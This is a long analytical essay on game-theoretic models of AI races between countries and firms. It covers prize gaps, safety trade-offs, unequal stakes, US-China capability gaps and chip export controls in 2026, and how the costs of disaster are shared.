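If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e. Say Arden leads by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of 0.9. Brill can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.6. With e at 1, Brill gets nothing if Arden wins, so it will take that gamble. Arden has to lower its safety until overtaking no longer pays, which happens at 0.3. With e at 0.5, Brill has less to lose from Arden's success, and Arden can stay at 0.6. (Knowing more about rivals generally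 raises the danger in this model, but that effect depends on the teams' positions more than on the prize.)

Armstrong and colleagues assume that skimping on safety makes a team faster. Under that assumption, they show that the prize gap affects both whether a team races and how much risk it accepts.

### Pausing beside a rival that races

Abraham and colleagues find that it never makes sense for a country to hold back while the other races, but Roussel and colleagues find that it sometimes does. Roussel and colleagues assign a payoff of 1 to a safe win, 1 − W to a safe loss, and −C to losing control of a superintelligent AI, where W is the winner's advantage, or prize gap. A country that races and wins keeps control of its AI with probability s, which they set at 0.85, while a country that pauses and wins always keeps control.

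The formulas also include σ, for uncertainty about the technology. A low σ makes a small boost in speed more decisive. The boost from racing is b = (1 − s)/σ. For two equally capable states:

- pausing is the best reply to a pause if C is at least W(1 − exp(−b))/(2(1 − s)) − 1
- pausing is the best reply to racing if C is at least sW(exp(b) − 1)/(2(1 − s)) − 1

With s at 0.85 and σ at 0.2, these thresholds come to about 1.76W − 1 and 3.16W − 1.

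| Winner's advantage (W) | C needed to pause beside a pausing rival | C needed to pause beside a racing rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | none | 0.6 |

Below both thresholds, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between the thresholds, the states are in a coordination game, called Trust. Above both, each state pauses whatever the other does, which is called Safe Harmony. In a fourth outcome, Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races, but this can happen only when the states' positions are unequal. If losing control is as bad as winning is good (C = 1), halving the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.5 moves two equal states from Trust to Safe Harmony.

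Pausing can be the best response to a racing rival here because the danger depends on who wins. With these numbers, a state that pauses while an equally capable rival races still wins about 32% of the time, and no disaster follows when it does. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, the harm occurs as soon as anyone races, so one country's restraint doesn't prevent it if another races.

Roussel and colleagues call the cautious option a moratorium, but in their formulas a state that pauses can still develop superintelligence, and without any risk. The thresholds therefore apply to slow, perfectly safe development, which makes the result less helpful to supporters of a ban than it first appears. The thresholds would probably be higher if pausing meant giving up the chance to win, or if careful development still carried some risk.

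Two of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Their affiliation doesn't affect the algebra, which anyone can check, but it is a reason to look closely at assumptions that favour a pause.

At the opposite extreme, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) concludes that the risk of even an enormous shared disaster would not deter a country once a race is under way. Each country compares deploying its AI first with letting the other do so. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 and costs 10 to deploy, with an 80% chance of being safe and a 20% chance of a disaster in which each country loses 500. If the winner takes everything, the first country can expect 80 − 100 − 10 = −30 and the second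 −100. A country would therefore deploy despite expecting a loss, because it would lose more by letting the other go first. Doubling the loss from a disaster lowers both results by 100, so going first is still better. In this example, neither country would want to go first if the second received at least 44% of the value.

The disaster doesn't affect the choice, for the same reason that c didn't when Brill was already racing. Tan leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys, which would give both countries zero, a better result than −30. Waiting also brings no safety benefit in this comparison, because the rival deploys an equally risky system at the same moment. If a country knew that its rival was years from being able to deploy, it could use the time to make its own system safer, and Tan agrees that reliable monitoring would allow this.

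Tan adds that fear of disaster could speed up a race. A country that considers its own AI safer than its rival's will think second place especially dangerous. If it puts its own chance of avoiding disaster at 80% and its rival's at 70%, going first appears to reduce its expected loss by a tenth of the damage a disaster would do, or 50 in the example. This motive grows with the severity of the disaster, and both countries can have it at once, since each can believe its own AI is safer.

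### What each side of the dispute assumes

The case for racing rests on a very low B. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes two people who make this case. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that any arms-control agreement would last, because "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". Hunter Ash argues on social media that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building AGI is the same act as using it, so a country that holds back would have no way to retaliate. He concludes that restraint could work only if the chance of disaster were well above 50%.

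The essay replies that 50% is the right threshold only if disaster is no worse than winning is good. It adds that fear of losing can never turn its coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct for its payoffs, but fear of losing raises the amount of trust a country needs before it should hold back. Suppose winning is worth 1, disaster is worth −18 and has a 10% chance, and nothing changes if neither side builds. If losing is worth 0, a country should hold back when it is more than 33% sure that its rival will. That threshold rises to 50% if losing is worth −1, and to 60% if losing is worth −2. So Ash's worry about being at a rival's mercy is relevant even if the race is a coordination game.

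Katzke and Futerman accept that B might be terrible but argue that c would then be very high too. An AI powerful enough to defeat a nuclear-armed state could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it. Rivals would have a reason to attack before it was finished. The few people in charge of it could also overpower their own country's institutions, for example in a coup. In all the models that let the prize gap vary independently, widening it makes racing more attractive. But if Katzke and Futerman are right, the gap can't widen without raising c, at least at the extreme.

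Their example gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their table gives the 2 to the cautious state, but their argument requires the reverse.) A state should then hold back if it is more than about 11% sure that the other will, so even poor verification would be enough. The threshold is this low only because they value mutual restraint so highly. The RAND example with second place worth 60 is also a coordination game, but there a country needs to be more than 80% sure that the other will hold back.

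Their argument also leaves open a middle case, in which AI might give the winner a large commercial and military advantage without letting it dominate anyone, and the added danger might be moderate. If A is 100, B is 70, x is 0.3 and c is 4, a country gains 6 and loses 4 by racing, so the countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from competition to keep a general technological lead over China, which they wrote in late 2024 was what most American politicians wanted. Their reasoning applies least well to this second kind of competition.

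In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) try to move away from the prisoner's dilemma in two steps. They begin with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 each for mutual restraint, 2 each for a mutual race and 0 for a state that holds back alone. They first lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, which leaves the dilemma in place. Then they lower the value of racing alone to 3, the same as mutual restraint, because coming first may not be decisive.

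A state with these payoffs does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but it does better by racing if its rival races. Even slight distrust would therefore lead it to race. For restraint to be secure, the further benefits that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect from cooperation would have to break the tie. However, their analysis keeps the payoff for falling behind at 0 throughout. If first place is less decisive, second place should be less bad, and that would weaken the reason to race when a rival does.

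The two sides also disagree about whether the rival's behaviour is fixed. Tan takes a rival's acceleration for granted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that one country's decision to race can provoke the other. They also argue that no race to AGI had begun by mid-2025, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and developers still published many of them. Even clear evidence that countries were hurrying would not show that hurrying was in their interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares such countries to cities that each rush to bring a wooden horse inside their gates before their enemies get one. The other cities' haste does not reveal whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

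### Whether being first is decisive

Much of the case for racing assumes that the first country to build AGI gets a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Katzke and Futerman argue that this would require a sudden jump in military capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. The AI would also have to disable other countries' nuclear deterrents.

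Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would be enough for one country to dominate another. If AI improves through many small steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. The leading country would also have to turn its better AI into military power. They cite earlier research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on technologies such as electricity, which suggests that this is unlikely to happen quickly. Armies need large numbers of drones and other weapons, which have to be manufactured.

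Followers can also catch up by training their own models on the outputs of the leader's model, a technique called distillation, or by stealing the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which experts generally placed AI companies at level two or three. Only the top level would protect against a determined effort by a well-resourced state, and companies could not reach it within a few months. If theft failed, a desperate follower could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

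Distillation and theft narrow the prize gap, though theft could also put a powerful model in the hands of a less careful country. Sabotage and bombing can deprive the leader of its prize, and they are also among the harms of a race and could start a war. Governments that consider both risks beforehand have less reason to race.

The main objection is that AI might speed up its own development so much that rivals could never close a lead of a few months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would make AI harder for anyone to control, and a country that loses control of its AI has no strategic advantage. This is a good reason to doubt that the prize is secure, but the prize could still be large for a country that keeps control, and a government confident in its own engineers may not be put off. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call none of their points conclusive. They accept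 that AI might help companies protect their models from theft, which would preserve a lead, though it is not yet known whether AI will help defenders more than attackers.

A government can therefore find racing worthwhile even if it thinks a decisive advantage is unlikely. Suppose Arden believes there is a 90% chance that the prize gap is only 10 and a 10% chance that it is 1,000. The average gap is 109. If racing raises Arden's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points, it is worth about 22, well above an expected harm of 10. But if the harm would be 200 in the case where the gap is 1,000, the average harm rises to 29, which exceeds the gain, and restraint becomes an equilibrium again. Arden's best choice depends mostly on how dangerous the race would be in the 10% case where coming first is decisive.

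## When countries have unequal stakes or unequal positions

In most of the games so far, the two countries were alike. But the United States and China may value first place differently, and one is ahead of the other. These differences can make a race fiercer, but they can also mean that one side gives up or that the other can slow down.

### Unequal stakes

In the simplest economic model of a contest, a country's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If Arden spends $30 billion and Brill spends $10 billion, Arden has a 75% chance of winning. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock.

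Let v₁ be how much more Arden gets by coming first than by coming second, and v₂ the same for Brill. These are their stakes. If they spend x₁ and x₂, Arden's expected gain from competing is:

v₁x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁

Arden should keep spending until one more dollar buys only a dollar's worth of extra chance, which happens when v₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)². The same reasoning gives v₂x₁ = (x₁ + x₂)² for Brill. Together these mean that x₁/x₂ = v₁/v₂, so each country spends in proportion to its stake. Putting this back into either condition gives the total effort:

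x₁ + x₂ = v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂)

| Arden's stake | Brill's stake | Arden's effort | Brill's effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 80 | 20 | 12.8 | 3.2 | 16 |
| 100 | 50 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 |

The first two rows divide the same total of 100 in different ways. Total effort is lower under the uneven division, because Brill has little reason to spend and Arden can win 80% of the time with almost the same effort as before. In the last row, Arden's stake is double what it was in the even split and Brill's is unchanged. Arden spends much more and Brill spends slightly less, so total effort rises. Total effort can never exceed the smaller stake, so if Brill's stake stays at 50, the total stays below 50 however large Arden's stake becomes.

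So when one country has more to gain, how fierce the race will be depends partly on why. If America's stake is larger than China's because China cares less than people thought, the contest is calmer, but if it is larger because America has come to care more, the contest is more intense.

Here, a country's stake is its own prize gap, not the value it places on finishing first. In the earlier example of unequal stakes, Brill valued first place more than Arden did but had the same prize gap, so they would spend the same amount in this contest.

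Greater effort also doesn't necessarily mean greater risk, because careful work can require more spending than a reckless shortcut. A country with more to gain may also have more to lose. Suppose first and second place are again worth $60 billion and $40 billion to Arden and $100 billion and $80 billion to Brill, racing alone guarantees first place, and a disaster would wipe out all of a country's gains. If the other country holds back, Arden can expect $50 billion by doing the same, so racing is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below about 17%. Brill can expect $90 billion by holding back, so it should race only if the chance is below 10%, even though first place is worth more to Brill than to Arden.

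### When a follower gambles

A head start reduces spending in much the same way as unequal stakes do, because the country behind has less hope of winning and the country ahead has less need to spend. If both stakes are 50 but Arden's chips and researchers make each of its dollars as effective as four of Brill's, each country spends 8, for a total of 16.

The choice that matters most for safety is whether to use a technology before anyone knows how to use it safely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this choice for two states developing a dangerous technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, it has some chance of moving up a level, and it decides whether to deploy the technology or wait.

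A state at level 3 can deploy without danger. Below that level, the most capable version a state can build gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of disaster. If it has a weaker version that it understands better, it can choose that instead. Coming second is less bad for a state than a disaster. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, "enmity" measures how much worse it is to come second than to win.

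A simplified calculation shows when the follower will gamble. Suppose winning is worth 0, coming second −80 and disaster −100, and the follower is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 20% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise the leader wins. Gambling is worth −66 and waiting −80, so it gambles. Two changes would make it wait:

- If coming second costs only 20, gambling is worth −24 and waiting −20.
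- If coming second costs 80 but the chance of winning is only 1%, gambling is worth about −81 and waiting −80.

A follower is therefore dangerous when it dreads losing and still has a real chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues find that the risk falls if such a follower catches up, because it can then deploy an equally capable system that it understands better. If enmity is only moderate, or the follower is weak, it waits to deploy until it has caught up, so catching up raises the risk. They expect that Russia might take great risks to match a new American weapon but Britain would not.

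If the leader expects the follower to gamble, it may itself deploy early to win before the follower causes a disaster. Between hostile states, the danger is often lowest when the follower is too far behind to win, and highest when it is behind but still has a chance.

Safety research can backfire in this model. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most capable version if the risk of doing so is below about 17%. Above that level, the follower may wait. Research that reduces the risk from just above 17% to just below it therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. Larger safety improvements reduce the danger, and so does lower enmity.

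These results depend on some generous assumptions, so real states could do worse. Stafford and colleagues assume that states can see each other's progress and that waiting always makes the technology safer in the end. Where several equilibria exist, they report the least dangerous one.

### What rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, ask what happens when states cannot see each other's progress. The set-up follows Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which safety lowers a state's performance, except that the better performer does not always win. If a state's performance is higher than its rival's by d, its chance of winning is:

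1/(1 + exp(−md))

The number m measures decisiveness, or how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. An advantage of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 5 and a 99% chance when m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety greatly improves the odds of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when success depends on finding an idea that works. By that standard, a race to train a larger version of a familiar AI model would be more decisive than a race to find a new kind of AI.

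When states learn that their capabilities are close, they cut safety sharply, because slightly less caution could put either of them in front. They take more care if they learn that they are far apart, because the follower has little chance of overtaking the leader. In one example with high enmity, the effect of revealing both sides' capabilities depends on m, which sets how much an advantage affects the chance of winning. Revealing them makes a disaster more likely when m is above 6 and less likely when it is below 6. When m is 6, an advantage of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and an advantage of 0.5 gives 95%.

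This qualifies Kreps' argument that states would be safer if they could follow each other's progress. Openness should help if the gap between them is wide or luck plays a large part, but it could do harm in a close race that a small advantage would decide.

The danger also grows if the loser can cause a disaster, for example because both states test risky systems along the way. A state's own caution then protects it only partly, so it has less reason to be careful. If the loser's choices matter as much as the winner's, enmity is 0.9 and no state knows its own capability, each state's safety level can fall to 55% of what it would otherwise be.

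The two models give different predictions for what happens when a hostile follower catches up. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the follower can become safer, because it has learned to handle the technology and may soon be able to win without danger. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, nobody learns anything by waiting, so being close only makes it more tempting to cut corners. For AI, much depends on how the follower catches up. A country that steals a model gets the capability without the safety experience it might have gained by doing its own research.

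### Races among many unlike players

In evolutionary models, players copy whoever is doing well rather than calculating their best reply. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), each player either follows safety precautions or ignores them and moves faster, at the risk of losing everything.

In a short race where every player competes with every other and unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast, unsafe behaviour tends to spread when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%, although everyone would be better off if everyone were safe. When Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated networks in which a few players have many connections and most have few, unsafe behaviour became less common under almost all conditions. A regular grid, in which every player has the same number of neighbours, made hardly any difference.

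A likely reason is that others copy the best-connected players. If one of these players is unsafe, its neighbours become unsafe too, and they all do badly. If it is safe, they all do well and stay safe.

Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could use inequality among firms and nations by focusing on an influential few. However, the players in their model differ only in how many others they compete with. They all have the same prize and the same choice of speeds, so the results are weak evidence about unequal stakes or positions. A network of about a thousand players is also a poor model of a race between two states.

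### Whether a longer lead buys safety

A lead gives a careful country time. If Arden is eight months ahead, it can spend several months testing a system and still release it first, which it couldn't do with a one-month lead. Several models support this. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level rises in step with its lead, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, the leader slows down when the risk is high. It seems to follow that anyone who cares about safety should want the more careful country to be well ahead.

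One objection is that the leader may use its lead to go faster. If AI can speed up its own development, a government may hope to turn an eight-month lead into a permanent one. Competition at home could also keep the leader from slowing down. An American laboratory that is eight months ahead of its Chinese rivals but one month ahead of another American laboratory can pause for only a month before the other American laboratory catches up. A country can use its lead for safety only if its leading laboratories slow down together, or if their government makes them.

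The follower may also gamble with nuclear weapons, as well as with AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that weaker states that are losing ground might let machines decide when to launch them. Even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

How the leader lengthens its lead also affects safety. The leader can improve its own research without hurting the follower, but holding the follower back may make it more hostile. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. If Arden's lead grows from 0.3 to 0.4 but enmity rises from 0.6 to 0.8, Arden's safety level stays at 0.5.

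### How far ahead the United States is

Since 2023, the most capable AI model has always been American, according to an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and judged it about eight months behind. The developer's own results had suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, as an examiner might with students and exam questions. It chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public.

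The choice of tests makes a large difference, as some of CAISI's results show:

| Test | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest (SMT 2025) | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
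| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% (estimated) | 39 |

Both models score close to full marks in mathematics, so that test can't show which is better. Developers can also prepare for public tests, or accidentally include the questions in their training data. Both problems may help explain why some reports describe the two countries as nearly level. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3%, but a gap of a few per cent can represent many months of work.

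A newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did somewhat better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, roughly matched an American model from six months earlier in overall capability and one from four months earlier in hacking. CAISI also judged it probably the best open-weight model at the time. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, which also suggests a fairly short lag.

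In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites, in tests by the evaluator Arena. But British and American government testers found it well behind at hacking. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the best American models gained the most serious kind of control over a target in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, and the best American models completed 28.5. These tests were preliminary and covered only hacking.

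In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Chris McGuire estimates the overall lag at six to eight months. That is reasonable for mid-2026, though four months is possible on some measures. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it is not a neutral judge. However, it explains its methods, and Epoch AI's average is similar.

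All these figures compare models that companies have released, so they leave out any lead in unreleased models. Months are also an imperfect measure of the gap. If AI starts to improve twice as fast, a follower that stays eight months behind will be twice as far behind in capability.

### Chip export controls

Export controls are the clearest case of a leader trying to keep its lead by holding the follower back. Until recently, American rules stopped many advanced chips from going to China but let Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that gap.

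Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that using advanced chips now requires a licence in any data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that the chips could reach unauthorised users. It exempts qualifying American companies in those countries.

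McGuire argues for cutting off China's access to computing power. Chinese companies copy part of the training process through distillation, and the United States probably can't stop this entirely. But they still need powerful chips for the rest of the training and to run the finished models, and American firms design nearly all suitable chips. The White House has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. McGuire concludes that China is becoming more dependent on American technology, so tighter controls could have a real effect.

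The extra lead might still be short. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the controls and a crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Nine months would be only one month more than the lag CAISI measured in April and three months more than the lag it measured for GLM-5.2. We also don't know how much of the present lead comes from earlier controls, because we can't observe how Chinese models would have developed without them.

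It is also unclear whether the United States would use the time for safety. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), part of the Commerce Department, announced the rule, it cited national security and American leadership in technology but did not mention gaining time for tests. The United States could still use its lead for safety, but export controls do not require any American laboratory to slow down.

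China's likely response is harder to predict. China is six to eight months behind and can build a model like Kimi K3, which makes it a capable follower. In Stafford and colleagues' model, that is the most dangerous position if enmity is high. Controls strict enough to leave China no hope of catching up could lower the risk in that model, but a nine-month lag is not large enough to do that. Weaker controls might raise the risk by adding a month or two to the lead while making China more hostile.

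Supporters of the controls can reply that China might catch up without them, and that Emery-Xu and colleagues' model gives reason to fear a close race when both sides know it is close. This reply is strongest if a small advantage in AI would be decisive. By early December 2026 the rule had been in force for barely two weeks, too short a time to show whether its supporters or critics are right. The argument that a lead improves safety would gain support if American laboratories began to test their models for longer as China fell further behind.

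### Whether both countries want the same prize

The contest models assume that both countries want to win the same thing, but Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, thinks the United States and China do not. He compares the United States to a sprinter and China to a marathon runner. In his view, the Trump administration is focused on who develops superintelligence first, while in China self-improving AI does not yet look imminent. Beijing has put more work into regulating AI at home and offers its rules as a model to trading partners that adopt Chinese AI.

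Rendall and colleagues also judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". For the United States, they quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a commission that advised Congress in 2024 to fund an AGI project like the wartime atomic bomb programme.

If this is right, there are two contests with unequal stakes, one for the frontier and one for wide adoption. If both countries value victory in each contest at 60, total effort is 30 in each. If the United States instead values the frontier at 100 and adoption at 20, and China the reverse, total effort falls to about 17 in each contest, although the stakes add up to the same amount. But most of the fall in the frontier contest is on China's side. American effort there drops only from 15 to 14, so the United States would still hurry nearly as much.

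A mistake about China's aims could make things much worse. If American officials wrongly believe that China also values the frontier at 100, they will spend 25. China's best reply would then be to spend nothing, since its first dollar would buy a chance worth only 80 cents, and the United States would be racing alone. But China might instead take the American spending as a sign that the frontier is worth more than it had thought, which would make the mistaken belief true.

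The case for export controls would also change if the United States and China wanted different prizes. Companies need advanced chips both to train models and to run them for millions of users. If China mainly wants wide adoption, the controls threaten its main goal for the sake of a frontier race it cares less about, and they are less necessary for protecting the American position in that race. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, adds that American frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper, open ones, so adoption might be the more valuable prize.

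The evidence for two separate races is mostly a matter of interpretation. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 is comparable to the best American models, and McGuire describes China as using every available means to stay close behind. Chinese companies may well want to reach the frontier even if their government cares more about adoption.

China may also have chosen the marathon because it lacks the chips for a sprint. A country short of chips would concentrate on cheap, widely used models even if it valued the frontier as highly as its rival does. Its restraint would then come from being behind rather than from having less at stake, and it might start to sprint as soon as it had enough chips.

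## Whether speed costs safety and who bears the harm

Most models of an AI race assume that a country gets ahead by taking less care. If safety work took no time or money, states could move faster without investing less in safety, and the argument's third premise would be false. Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how much of the damage falls on other countries.

### What safety work costs

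Testing delays revenue from a model the developer has already paid for. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in June and needs until September to test it for dangerous behaviour. If a rival releases a similar model in July, the laboratory loses two months of sales and perhaps some customers for good. Fixing any serious fault the tests uncover would delay the release further. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

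Safety research also uses chips that could be used for other work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers (45%), research to make its models more capable (50%) and safety research (5%). At those shares, it takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field.

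In Gan's equations, safety knowledge builds up 1.5 times as fast if the laboratory raises safety's share of its chips from 5% to 20%. Taking the extra chips from capability research stretches the 18 months to about 20. The delay is short partly because computing power doubles every six months, so a slower laboratory does its later work with more chips. Taking the extra chips from customers instead causes no delay, but the laboratory loses a third of the computing power that earns it money.

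Safety work can take time or reduce revenue, so a developer that is short of money might skimp on it even without a rival. Some of this work adds very little delay, because one team can test a model while another starts on the next.

### When safety pays

Safety can also be profitable, because customers avoid products that embarrass them, courts can make companies pay for damage, and an accident can force a developer to withdraw a product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The language model lowers the firms' costs but sometimes makes expensive mistakes, such as giving a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

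In Tsoy's model, each firm's cost per unit of output is:

a + b/n^β

Here, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive mistakes are, n is the amount of safety training data, and β measures how quickly more data reduces mistakes. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the cost of mistakes. The developer first decides how much safety training to pay for and then bargains with each firm over the price of access. The firms can add their own safety training before competing for customers.

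Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit. A firm that makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The developer may invest too little because it must bargain over the price and receives only part of the value its safety work creates. A legal minimum raises safety investment in this model, although a strict one lowers profits and might drive the developer out of the market.

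Rivalry therefore increases safety investment for the travel agencies, the opposite of what the third premise predicts. But Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. The mistakes in the model are common and fairly minor, and the firm that makes them bears the loss. Safety training never delays a release, and the main version has only one developer, so developers don't race each other. The result is a good reason to expect competition to make chatbots more reliable, but not to expect it to protect against a rare disaster that no customer has experienced.

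Liability also works less well as the damage grows. A company worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion of damage can lose at most $500 billion, so even a strict court could make it pay for only a tenth of the harm. Victims abroad may not be able to sue at all.

### Who bears the loss

A country that hurries keeps most of the gain but may bear only part of the loss. Suppose Arden gains $12 billion by hurrying but causes an expected $30 billion of damage, split equally among Arden, Brill and Cass, which builds no frontier AI. Arden gains $12 billion and loses $10 billion, so it hurries, and the three countries together are $18 billion worse off. If Arden had to bear all the damage, it would not hurry.

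Arden would make this choice even without a rival. It would also do so if first and second place were worth the same, provided that getting AI sooner was worth $12 billion. Removing either the shared harm or the prize gap would therefore still leave the other as a reason to go too fast.

How much damage crosses borders depends on what goes wrong. An unfair hiring program mostly harms people in the country that uses it, but an engineered virus or an AI that copies itself across computer networks could harm people everywhere. So the fourth premise is strongest for the worst accidents.

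In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds, letting them revise their answers after seeing other people's. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competition between developers or states would cause a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. With practical safeguards, the estimate fell to between 5% and 10%. They considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks in general, and developers and governments most responsible for addressing them.

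These figures are averages of opinions. The survey also counted a loss of $100 billion, only about 0.3% of US GDP, as a catastrophe. It compared the public with developers and governments rather than comparing countries, so it supports the idea that racers impose harm on other people but provides little evidence of how much of that harm falls abroad.

### How far two rivals go

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model how far two firms will push a dangerous technology before they stop. Both firms advance at the same speed until each chooses to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own level of technology and falls with its rival's. Each further step by the more advanced firm may set off a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, there is no further risk of disaster and they keep earning profits.

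A firm keeps developing AI as long as the percentage increase in its profits exceeds the percentage chance of disaster. Suppose another month of development would permanently raise profits by 2% but has a 1% chance of ending them. The firm continues because the 2% gain outweighs the expected loss of about 1% of future profits. It would stop if the risk rose to 2% a month.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the technology always ends up between two limits. The lower limit is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The upper limit is the point where a firm would stop if its rival were level with it and about to stop. Past the upper limit, a firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and do best by stopping too, so neither goes further. Before the upper limit, each firm may be too optimistic about winning customers with another step forward,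 because its rival takes the same step and the market shares don't change.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, competition for customers raises the risk that firms accept. If the firms always split the market equally, their formulas imply that both stop when the total chance of disaster reaches about 22%. If a lead of one unit on the technology scale wins 73% of the market, they stop when that chance is between 44% and 78%, and at 78% in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute. Even 22% is a high risk, but the firms count only their own lost profits.

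In this model, firms stop development sooner when the technology is more dangerous. But Fudenberg and Koh show that the effect can reverse if the danger persists after development stops. Firms that already face a high risk have less future profit to protect, so they may race for longer.

Slow detection makes stopping less attractive because a firm that stops falls behind while its unaware rival keeps advancing and the danger persists. If detection takes long enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, although equilibria in which both firms stop still exist. In one numerical example, this happens only when the average delay is more than 15 times the average time to disaster, so slow detection alone would rarely be ruinous there. When detection is fast, the firms go only slightly past the upper limit on average.

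Distrust can be worse. If each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be irrational and never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because a firm that stops will probably get nothing in return. In the same example, with fairly fast news, this happens when each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster. At 50%, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%.

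The trust needed is low because the technology in the example is extremely dangerous, with a disaster rate twice the rate at which advancing raises profit. Firms need more trust when the danger is moderate. If the disaster rate is only 20% higher than the profit rate, the threshold rises from 9% to about 38%. Faster news can also backfire when trust is low, because each firm loses less by continuing until it sees the other stop.

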